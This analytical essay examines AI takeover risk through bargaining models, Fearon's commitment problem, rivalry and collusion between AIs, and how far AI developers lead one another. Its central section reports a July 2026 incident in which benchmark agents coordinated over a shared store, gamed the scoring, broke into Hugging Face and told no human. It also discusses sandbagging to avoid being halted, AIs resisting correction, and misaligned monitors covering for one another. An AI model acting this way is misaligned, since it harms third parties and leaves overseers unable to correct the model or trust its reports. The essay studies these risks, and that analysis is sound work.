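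Mohseni considers a case where 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as chips. This group stays above its baseline until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all. The majority already needs the AI to care about it a great deal at a θ of 0.5 to stay above its own baseline. But this gap comes from assuming that the majority has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If Mohseni assumes the same bargaining power and conflict losses for both groups, the majority needs no care from the AI at a θ of 0.5.

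This matters for proposals to keep AI safe by controlling chips and data centres. Such control gives leverage to whoever holds it, and everyone else has to rely on them to share the benefits. The same is true if AI remains an obedient tool, because its owners are then the stronger party in the bargain.

### What happened to American horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose employers stopped needing them. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), point out that the number of American horses grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. Sixty years of rising demand for horses therefore gave no sign that demand would later fall.

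Tractors and motor vehicles then took over the rest of horses' work. According to Cowboy Way's *Horse and Mule Population In The USA*, there were over 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and just over 3 million in 1960, a fall of nearly 90%. Farmer Mac's *Pasture Prime* puts the peak at about 20 million for horses alone. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) attributes the decline to economics: an additional horse was no longer worth its feed and care. In Mohseni's terms, what horses added had fallen below what it took to keep them.

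In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief used this decline to warn of what machines might do to workers. As *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts, the warning seemed to be coming true in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10% after rising from one business cycle to the next. The long rise ended there. Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* that horses basically had one job, and that getting from "AI can do what humans do" to human obsolescence takes several more assumptions. People have moved into new kinds of work before, while horses hardly could. This is good evidence about machines that do some human jobs, but weaker evidence about AI and robots that could learn a new job as quickly as a person.

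Horses also owned nothing and couldn't vote. Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that people can live on capital when their labour is worth little, and can vote for policies that protect them, though ownership of capital is very uneven. A retired person with a pension and a house is in no danger when their labour loses its value, as horses were. People also wouldn't let an owner decide how many of them there should be, as owners did with horses.

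These differences protect people only while somebody enforces property rights and the results of elections. Mohseni objects that once people have lost their leverage, laws bind AI only if another AI enforces them or the AI's own design makes it obey. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects property rights to protect people forever, but it doesn't make horses a good comparison for people in the years before AI runs the courts and the police.

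The number of horses later recovered, and *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) put it at about ten million. Many of these horses lived comfortably because their owners enjoyed riding them. Mohseni calls this kind of relationship a care mutualism, in which the weaker side does well only because the stronger side cares about it.

### How much an AI would have to care

If an AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, it will leave them enough only if it cares about them. Mohseni represents how much the AI cares by a number α between 0 and 1, where the AI gives weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal.

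The weight it needs depends on what else it could do with the resources. An AI that can turn a hectare into a little of what it wants gives up little by leaving that hectare to people. A more capable AI gives up more, so it has to care more to make the same choice. If the AI has all the bargaining power, Mohseni finds that people stay above their baseline only if

α > κ/(κ + *m*)

Here κ (kappa) is what the AI gains from one more unit of resources, and *m* is what people gain from one more unit when they are at their baseline. With the fivefold rise in productivity, *m* is about 1.84. The table compares this case with one in which people's productivity rises in step with the AI's capability.

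| What the AI gains from a unit of resources (κ) | Weight needed if people's productivity stays at five times the old level | Weight needed if people's productivity rises as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 0.35 |

The exact weights depend on the units used to measure the two sides' welfare, so only the trends are meaningful. In the middle column, the AI has to care about almost nothing except people. A developer would have to get the AI's values nearly perfect, and later versions would have to keep those values, which depends partly on how well AIs monitor one another.

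The middle column assumes that the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that its use for resources grows without limit compared with people's. An AI that wanted only a million paperclips would have little use for resources beyond what those required. Mohseni accepts that the required weight stays well below 1 when the AI's goals are limited in this way. In the runs where people had the least leverage, the median weight was 0.98 if the value of the goal grew with capability and 0.51 if it didn't. Mohseni defends the assumption by pointing out that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal, but this doesn't show that AI systems will have such goals. No one yet knows how to predict the goals that training will produce.

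Another reply is that economic growth will reduce the share of resources needed to support people. The right-hand column and the condition for exchange both support this. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, people would need only 1% of them to live as well as before. As long as sustaining their work took no more than that, exchange could protect them until θ reached 0.99. Once the AI was fully independent of people, they would need to be able to destroy just over 1% of its output to stay protected.

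Mohseni answers that an AI with no concern for people still loses something by leaving them even 1% of resources, and that technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only so far. Growth helps as long as the share people need falls faster than their leverage does. Their leverage from work could fall to zero once robots replaced the last essential workers, but they would always need some share. Growth would still make it much easier to protect people by other means, because a modest threat, or an AI that cared modestly about them, would be enough.

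People may also want something that growth doesn't make easier to provide. Mohseni considers people who value both their own consumption and the ability to correct an AI. A correction could stop the AI from achieving its goal, so the AI has a reason to resist even if its goal is satiable. The more effective human oversight is, the more the AI has to care about people to accept it. Suppose people care equally about consumption and the ability to correct the AI, and the AI expects to achieve its goal fully if nobody corrects it. Then it must give human welfare a weight of at least 0.17 to accept a 10% chance of correction, and at least 0.67 to accept certain correction.

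### Acting before the balance shifts

People who expect worse terms later have a reason to act while they are still strong. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), explained how this can lead to war between states that would both prefer peace. The cause is a commitment problem, in which a side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms later.

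Suppose people and an AI divide the world's output each year. People would have a 70% chance of winning a war this year but only a 20% chance from next year onwards. Each side would lose the equivalent of one year's total output in a war, and the winner would take everything afterwards. Both sides value each year's output at nine-tenths of the previous year's, so all output from now on is worth 10 times one year's output. Fighting now is then worth 7 − 1 = 6 years of output to people and 3 − 1 = 2 to the AI. Both would prefer a permanent split of 70% for people and 30% for the AI, which would be worth 7 and 3 respectively.

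But next year, fighting would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1 to people. The AI could then cut their share to 10% a year, which is also worth 1, and they would have no reason to fight. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's output to keep the peace, they would get a total of 1.9, with 1 now and 0.9 from all later years. They do better by attacking now, though both sides end up worse off than under the permanent split.

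Fearon's general condition for such an attack is

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *δ*)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the declining side's cost of war and *δ* is its patience. In the example, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01.

People attack here to avoid the peace they would otherwise have to accept, even though neither side has misjudged the other and people don't expect the AI ever to attack them. Fearon's historical example is 1914, when German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder against Austria in the Balkans. This fear made them more willing to risk war, but Fearon doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

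Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's argument to AI systems with roughly human abilities. He expects their chance of winning a conflict to rise as developers use more data and computing power, and the rise may be very sudden once AI systems improve each other. Sudden jumps are more dangerous than steady growth because two sides can often adjust their terms to a gradual change. The AI may also foresee that people will want to act early, and attack first.

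Some of the concessions that people and AI would bargain over make the problem worse, because they weaken whoever makes them in every later negotiation. An AI would weaken itself this way by agreeing to an off-switch, as would people by letting an AI improve itself. Fearon describes a similar difficulty in 1939, when Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. Goldstein proposes limiting increases in AI capabilities. An AI might even want such a limit. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain by restraining its own growth if this prevents an attack, and the same could be true of an AI.

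Fearon's model exaggerates what people would gain by acting early, because victory in the model is permanent. People who destroyed a dangerous AI would still know how to build another, and they would have to keep anyone from doing so year after year. But they might be able to act without a war, by stopping the development of more capable systems while they still control the hardware.

Mohseni models people's choice between halting AI at its present level, which keeps their current terms, and letting it become more capable and independent, which means accepting new ones. They halt if they expect the new terms to be worse, even when both sides could have gained from a different division of the larger output. A binding promise from the AI would solve this, but it would have to hold even though the AI might later outwit its enforcers. Mohseni therefore recommends building ways to bind AI while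 people can still halt it.

If an AI cares moderately about people, they can be more likely to halt AI even when doing so leaves both sides worse off. In one worked case, this happened in 65% of possible futures when the AI didn't care about people at all, and in 86% when it gave their welfare a weight of 0.8. The more caring AI gave people everything in the first period, so they had more to lose when it became much more capable and its own goal counted for more. These losses disappeared once the weight passed about 0.995.

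People also have to know when to halt an AI. If they would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, a capable AI gains by deliberately doing badly on tests. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to it, and testers catch half of all attempts to hide ability. It will then hide its ability if the drawbacks of doing so amount to less than 50. Mohseni points out that an AI with good values might do this too if it wanted to continue, so catching an AI hiding its ability wouldn't show that it was misaligned. He suggests that the decision to halt an AI shouldn't depend on capability alone.

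### An AI with little reason to fight

The danger of conflict might also pass as AI becomes stronger. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that as people lose influence, harming them becomes easier for AIs but less useful. Almost nobody has a reason to fight hunter-gatherers, for example, because they control none of the world's main governments. If they controlled those governments, they would be a serious obstacle to other people's plans.

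Barnett considers the objection that people kill wild animals without seeing them as a threat, for example by clearing a forest. He replies, much as Assadi does, that people can negotiate and that AIs will want to protect the weak because newer AIs will overtake them in turn. He adds that people might enhance their own minds to keep up with AI.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects in the comments that a peaceful settlement can amount to extortion. An AI that would profit from a pandemic could offer not to start one if people paid it. Paying would be better for both sides than a pandemic, but the AI could then demand more, and other AIs could do the same. The terms would get worse as people became less able to resist. Byrnes suggests that the AIs might eventually offer people a painless death in return for not resisting, and that even this would be better for both sides than a war.

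Barnett accepts that extortion could happen but doubts that it would leave people worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He thinks people could still expect something like a comfortable retirement, though he admits that he hasn't fully defended this view. Total wealth can grow while the weaker side ends up with less, as in the example of the village by the lake, which lost a third of its fish even though the total catch rose from 60 tonnes to 100.

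Mohseni agrees with part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, they keep what they had before even when bargaining fails. But people lose even to an AI that isn't hostile if it wants the same land, energy and materials and can pay more for them.

Barnett gives a good reason why a strong AI might not attack people to get them out of its way. But hunter-gatherers are a poor example of a group that others leave alone, because farmers and governments took most of the land they once used. Their land stayed just as valuable after their loss of influence made them less of a threat.

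## Whether rival AIs would hold each other back

An AI that no longer needed people might still leave them alone if it had to worry about other AIs. Lee's hope that people could use one AI against another depends on the same rivalry. That rivalry protects people only if the AIs don't collude, which is hard to predict. The best-documented case of AI agents working together against their developer's wishes happened in July 2026, and those agents had very little reason to be rivals.

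### Why AIs might compete

Several companies train leading AI models, each with its own choices about data and later training. If developers can't reliably give their systems the goals they intend, the systems are unlikely to end up with exactly the same goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems probably couldn't keep doing so if an AI that wants paperclips took over. It would probably do better with people in charge, since they might keep running it for the theorems. So people could benefit from rivalry between AIs even if none of the AIs were aligned with them.

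Copies of one model could also be rivals. If training makes each copy want to keep running, copy A wants A to keep running and copy B wants B to keep running, so they may compete for the same computer. Philosophers call such preferences indexical, because what they refer to depends on who holds them. Two parents who each want "my child" to win a school's only scholarship are opponents for the same reason.

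A rogue AI would also find it hard to recruit an AI with other goals, which might doubt that it would get the promised reward. Suppose an AI gets 10 by working for people, and a rogue offers it 40 for joining a takeover that has an even chance of success. If the rogue is certain to keep its promise after winning, the offer is worth 20 on average and the AI accepts. If there is only a 30% chance that the rogue will keep its promise, the offer is worth 6, and the AI does better to stay loyal, or to report the plot if people reward informers. In selectorate theory, a challenger has the same difficulty recruiting helpers.

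As long as AIs need human helpers, they would also have to compete for them. A data-centre owner who secretly hosts one rogue AI has less room for another, so the second AI has a reason to expose the arrangement.

Even if AIs did become good at working together, they would probably improve gradually. Today's systems can't merge into one agent, and people might see groups of them cooperating in small ways long before they could cooperate well enough to take over. People could then separate them or stop making them better at cooperating. This is plausible, but it requires somebody to recognise the early cases as warning signs.

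### Why they might collude anyway

Developers train their models on much the same public text, using similar methods. The resulting AIs might be more like each other than like people, and they might share a grievance, because their owners can delete them. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs legal rights would remove some of that grievance.

AIs with quite different goals could also gain by colluding. Suppose people control 80 units of resources and two AIs control 10 each. If the AIs join forces, win, and use up 20 units in the fight, they can split the remaining 80 and have 40 each. One can use its share to make paperclips and the other can use its share to prove theorems. Their different goals give them no more reason to fight each other than to fight people, who have more resources to take.

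A lot depends on whether AIs can trust each other to keep to a division of the gains. They might have ways of building trust that people lack. One AI could let another run copies of it in thousands of test situations before they made a deal. Two AIs might also jointly design a successor that pursued both their goals and put it in charge, so that neither had to trust the other afterwards. But a copy that behaves well in tests may behave differently when the stakes are real, a problem developers already have with AI systems. And if one AI is growing faster, it may be unable to commit to sharing the gains later, so the other may prefer to side with people while its help is still useful to them.

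An AI that wants exactly what the rogue wants doesn't need a promise to join it. In the earlier example, it would help bring about the result no matter which of them ended up holding the resources. The risk of collusion is therefore greatest among copies of one model that care about the same outcome and don't mind which copy brings it about.

### What copies can do without talking

Some people expect copies of an AI to cooperate perfectly because they make decisions in the same way. This argument has some merit. In the prisoner's dilemma that Salib and Goldstein describe, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But an AI facing an exact copy of itself can reason that the copy will follow the same argument to the same conclusion. Either both will attack or both will hold back, and both prefer the second outcome.

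This reasoning works only if the copies are in the same position. Two copies that have spent a week on different jobs have different information, and one may see an opportunity that the other doesn't know about. Thinking alike can even make coordination harder when the copies need to do different things. Suppose ten copies must divide ten jobs among themselves without communicating. If they all reason identically, they all pick the same job and leave nine undone. If each picks at random, they cover six or seven jobs on average.

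To do better, the copies need to exchange messages, settle who does what, and check that each message comes from the copy named as its sender. Large companies put a lot of effort into this even when their staff want the same thing. Copies would probably find it easier than people do, but they would still have to do it. Several hundred copies did so in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face attack

That month OpenAI was testing two models' hacking abilities on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent, or run of a model on one task, had to use a known flaw in a piece of software to capture a "flag", a hidden string of data. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but they could all fetch software from the same internal store, and some found that they could leave each other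 messages there.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. The three, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July.

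Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They didn't just submit it, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and hundreds of them divided the work into projects. While it was active, one agent issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

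Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent that still had a very large budget worried that it would forfeit its own chance, but after others urged it on, it concluded "Sacrifice rational." Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall of Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, who found this focus on the collective one of the most striking parts of the investigation.

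On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke in the next day, and about 700 eventually took part. According to OpenAI, they ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

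The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked and were less interested in stealing answers. An AI tool reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents from the busiest hour of recruitment and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the collective. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful.

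About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined, so at most about 50 of them stayed out. Most of the other non-participants had probably stopped running by then or arrived too late. Before the attack, agents on the board mostly exchanged ways to cheat, though some helped each other look for proper solutions.

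The investigators found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and kept away from it. Another took part but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. In a third case, an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and dropped the idea when a second agent objected that this would be social engineering. One agent therefore held another back, but only from sending an email, and both were using computers without authorisation at the time.

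None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the chance that none of them would do so would have been less than one in a thousand. Either each agent's chance was much smaller than 1% or, more likely, the agents were not independent, and the same cause kept nearly all of them quiet. Having 700 potential informers drawn from the same model may therefore provide little more protection than having one.

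### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected unusual activity by agents inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI staff investigated on 20 July and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made the connection public on 21 July.

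There had been earlier warnings. OpenAI traces the habit of leaving messages to 12 May, when an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note asking for it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on duty linked it to agents using the software store as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. Heavy use by the agents then crashed the store on 4 July. After finding that someone had taken administrator control of the store, OpenAI replaced it with a clean copy and resumed testing on 7 July. The people in charge of the response hadn't understood what the message board meant, and a new one appeared the next day.

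The break-in at Hugging Face weakens the hope that people will notice AIs learning to cooperate and step in early. OpenAI's agents had been cooperating in small ways for two months, and some staff had seen it, but the company restarted the tests anyway. The incident gives more support to the wider argument that other powers can help check an AI takeover. Hugging Face, which had its own interests and security staff, discovered the break-in and cut off the agents' access before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

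In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published by Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, describes the incident as a major warning shot and possibly the last. Mother Jones reports that, compared with incidents six months earlier, it felt to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That seems too high if it refers to the agents' goal. They were trying to pass a test, seldom considered hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks, and could run only as long as OpenAI's computers ran them. The estimate is easier to defend as a judgement about how the agents were organised, because a group with a more dangerous goal could have divided up its work in the same way.

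### Copies are weak evidence about rivals

About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a single internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They had almost nothing to compete over. One agent could pass its test without making another fail, and a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task. Many of the agents that sacrificed their chances of passing believed they had already spoiled them by seeing the flag too early. Rival AIs fighting for control of the world's data centres would be in a very different position.

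OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It did some of that training while agents were using the earlier message board, so the model may have learned to look for one. The agents ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, and nobody had asked them to watch each other. An agent that received an assignment over the board may have taken it for a legitimate instruction.

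The attack is much better evidence about copies. The investigators noticed hardly any agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing, which counts against the idea that copies will usually put themselves first. Agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense, possibly because the reader and the writer were the same model. But cooperation took work. Agents overwrote each other's files, and one gave the others 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. When another accidentally posted under the wrong name and set off something it hadn't intended, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. The agents had gone from a single request for help to signed messages in under five days.

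Agents can also help each other without any agreement. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain administrator control. Two AIs that would never make a deal could still weaken people's defences in turn, each exploiting the damage the other had done.

A more informative test would use models from different companies and give them conflicting goals. Researchers could let one model discover that another was breaking the rules, vary how much it would gain by reporting this, and give the two a private channel in which to bargain. If the models kept each other's secrets even when they had much to gain by reporting, that would seriously weaken the case for relying on rivalry. Ready reporting would be encouraging, though a model might report a minor offence in a test and still join a takeover that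 was likely to succeed.

### AIs as police

The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to check the first one's work, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

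Wijk and colleagues didn't notice Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. Greenblatt had no strong reason to think Sol would sabotage the investigation. He told readers to expect less of future models, according to Mother Jones.

Mohseni models what can happen when the monitors come from the same population as the AIs they monitor. An aligned AI leaves people a share *x*<sub>a</sub> of its resources, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Both kinds grow in proportion to what they keep. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability *q* and take away a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources, so it loses a fraction σ*q* on average. The misaligned kind spreads if this loss is less than *x*<sub>a</sub>, the share an aligned AI gives up.

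In the model, misaligned monitors never report anyone. If *z* is the misaligned share of the population and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of detection when every monitor is honest, the actual chance is *q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *z*). Detection gets worse as the misaligned AIs spread, which helps them spread further. The two kinds do equally well when σ*q*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *z*) = *x*<sub>a</sub>, and solving for *z* gives the tipping point:

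*z* = 1 − *x*<sub>a</sub>/(σ*q*<sub>0</sub>)

Suppose aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources, honest monitors would catch half of all misaligned AIs, and those caught lose 80% of what they have. The tipping point is then 1 − 0.2/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.5.

| Misaligned share of the population | Chance of catching a misaligned AI | What a misaligned AI keeps on average | What an aligned AI keeps |
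|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 25% | 37.5% | 70% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 75% | 12.5% | 90% | 80% |

Below one half, misaligned AIs shrink as a share of the population and eventually disappear. Above it, they take over.

If honest monitors caught only 30% of misaligned AIs, the tipping point would fall to about one in six, and at 25% or less there would be no safe level. Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AIs become more capable and better at hiding things. Aligned AIs are also at a disadvantage in this model because they leave resources to people. If they left people 40% of their resources instead of 20%, even a few misaligned AIs could spread. If economic growth allowed people to live well on 5%, the tipping point would rise to 87.5%.

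The model assumes a slow contest in which misaligned AIs start out rare. But a company that updates its AI may replace every copy within days, and if the new version is misaligned, the population can pass the tipping point before any monitor detects the problem. Developers and customers can also reduce the number of misaligned AIs, because they choose which models to copy. Mohseni counts a developer's decision to retire a misaligned model as one of the penalties, so people who keep that power can do more than fine a misaligned AI.

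Another assumption, that every misaligned monitor covers for every other misaligned AI, favours collusion. Rivals with different goals might inform on each other to weaken the competition. If just half of the misaligned monitors in the example still reported what they saw, the chance of detection would fall only from 50% to 25% as the whole population became misaligned. A misaligned AI would then lose at least 20% on average, as much as an aligned one gives away, so misaligned AIs could never take over starting from a smaller share.

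Mohseni recommends taking monitors from outside the population they watch. If the chance of detection stayed at 50% however many AIs were misaligned, misaligned AIs would lose 40% of their resources on average and would die out from any starting point. Human monitors are outside the population but can't read all the material that needs checking. A model from another company would be a better monitor than a copy of the AI being watched, but it's only partly outside the population if its developer trained it in much the same way.

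### A balance that leaves people out

Rivalry between AIs could stop any one of them from dominating the others and still not protect people. Several AIs could take power from people together while each kept the others from getting too strong.

Rivals of this kind defend what matters to them. In the late eighteenth century, Prussia, Austria and Russia each worried that the others would become too powerful. They dealt with this partly by dividing all of Poland among themselves in three stages, and none of them had to defeat the other two. Several AIs could divide people's land and power stations in the same way, and each might insist on a share because it didn't trust the others. If they fought instead, the fighting would happen where people live.

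Some of the AIs might care about people, but Mohseni finds that this helps less than one would hope. When one AI gives people resources, all the other AIs that care about people benefit too, so each has an incentive to let the others give. AIs that give less also keep more and grow faster. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share falls to their pre-AI baseline or below it, so a single well-aligned AI among several can't guarantee people a good outcome. Competition among the AIs for human workers and residents would also fade as machines learned to do people's work.

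People get the most from rivalry while their support can still decide who wins. Suppose one AI controls 45% of the world's resources, another controls 40%, and people have 15%. Whichever AI people side with has a majority, so both have a reason to offer them good terms. For the same reason, small parties in divided parliaments often get more than their number of seats would suggest. If the first AI grows to 60%, people can no longer decide who wins. They also lose their influence if the shares stay the same but the two AIs make a deal with each other, just as a small party does when its larger rivals govern together.

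## Whether one AI could get far ahead of the rest

In that example, the larger AI can't rule alone with 45% of the world's resources, but with 60% it has a decisive lead. Rivals can hold each other back only while the gap between them is fairly small.

A rough calculation shows how small a decisive lead could be. Suppose an AI's power is the number of chips it runs on multiplied by what it achieves with each chip. If a company has 20% of the world's chips, everyone else has four times as many, so its AI would have to achieve more than four times as much per chip to overpower all the others combined. With 40% of the chips, it would have to achieve only a little more than one and a half times as much. The calculation leaves out armies, factories and everything else that AI doesn't run, so a decisive lead would have to be larger than this today. But a company could gain one through better AI,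 more chips or both.

### Chips, theft and secrecy

A leading company could stop selling its AI and use the freed chips for research. If half its chips serve customers, this would double the number it could use for research. However, it would lose the revenue that pays for new chips, and rivals and governments would notice. A company that keeps selling can build its lead more gradually, because better models bring in money for chips, which help train better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says this is plainly happening already.

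Governments can also widen the gap. The United States has tightened its rules on renting out AI chips in Asia. Chinese developers had relied on these rentals, and one developer, Zhipu, has reportedly delayed its models. Chinese developers may also find it harder to use distillation (training a model on the output of a stronger one) because American companies have improved their defences. Several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the two changes could leave Chinese models nine months behind, compared with three to six months before.

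Stealing an AI model usually narrows the gap between thief and victim, because both end up with the same model. The thief gets ahead only if it has more chips or can stop the victim from using its own. A rogue AI that copied itself out of its developer's data centre would have the same problem, since the developer would still have the original and far more hardware to run it on.

A company can also keep an ability to itself. OpenAI offers its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic similarly restricts Claude Mythos 5.2, a version of its best model with fewer safeguards, to organisations it has verified. These limits make misuse less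 likely, but they also leave a powerful ability in fewer hands. An attacker can use a flaw only until it is fixed, so how long the advantage lasts depends largely on whether the company reports what its model finds.

### How close the leading models are

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. Developers sometimes overtake their own models, so the lead moves between companies less often. Globaia counts 12 changes between companies, up to a later date.

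The race was still close in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon just behind. In late November, Parekh (2026), writing in *AI*, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174. Globaia also puts the top of the index at 174.

Some of the 17 changes were probably within the margin of error. In Epoch AI's figures from May 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, but the plausible range for each was about 155 to 165. Such overlap makes the count less meaningful but strengthens the case that the leading companies are close together.

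A lead in time isn't enough to give an AI developer power over others. OpenAI was ahead for a year with GPT-4 and gained none, because GPT-4 could do little without people. A month's lead might matter more if the leading system could do nearly everything.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. It also found that every model to lead the index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

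Hacking ability bears more directly on a conflict. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. On short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as one released almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, but it used different tests, so the two results don't show that the gap has grown again.

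### What a lag in months is worth

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish, measured by the time a skilled person needs to do them. Globaia reports that this length doubles every four months. At that rate, when the leader can finish 32-hour tasks, a rival four months behind can finish 16-hour tasks. If the length doubled every month, the same rival could finish only 2-hour tasks.

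The factor is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time:

| Lag | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |

Being able to finish tasks twice as long doesn't make an AI twice as powerful, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that doubles at regular intervals. The company with 20% of the world's chips needed its AI to achieve four times as much per chip as everyone else's. If the amount an AI could achieve per chip doubled every four months, the company would need an eight-month lead, longer than any since GPT-4's. If it doubled every month, a two-month lead would be enough.

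The record so far supports Lee's expectation, in Understanding AI, that rivals would be only a few months behind the best AI. It is much weaker evidence on whether advice from the second-best AI would keep people safe during those months, because that depends on how fast the best AI is improving.

The table assumes that followers stay the same number of months behind. They could fall further behind if the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's research. They could also catch up, since copying an idea is easier than coming up with it.

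A lag in months is also slow to show that one developer has pulled far ahead. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model equals and counting the months between their releases. If the best closed model became ten times as capable tomorrow, the lag would stay the same at first, then grow by only one month for every month in which nobody caught up. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

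### What public scores leave out

Public rankings mostly compare models that companies have chosen to release. If one company releases its models at once and another holds each back for three months, the second is three months ahead when their released models score the same. Rankings also leave out how many copies of a model each company can run. A company with five times as many chips as a rival has a large advantage even if their models are equally good, because it can run more copies.

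Even for released models, the size of the gap between two models depends heavily on the test. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in November 2026, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. On the Arena website, where people vote between two anonymous answers, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the same two models at 1,503 and 1,482. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Claude's answer only about 53% of the time. Neither test measures how well a model would do against an opponent that was trying to stop it.

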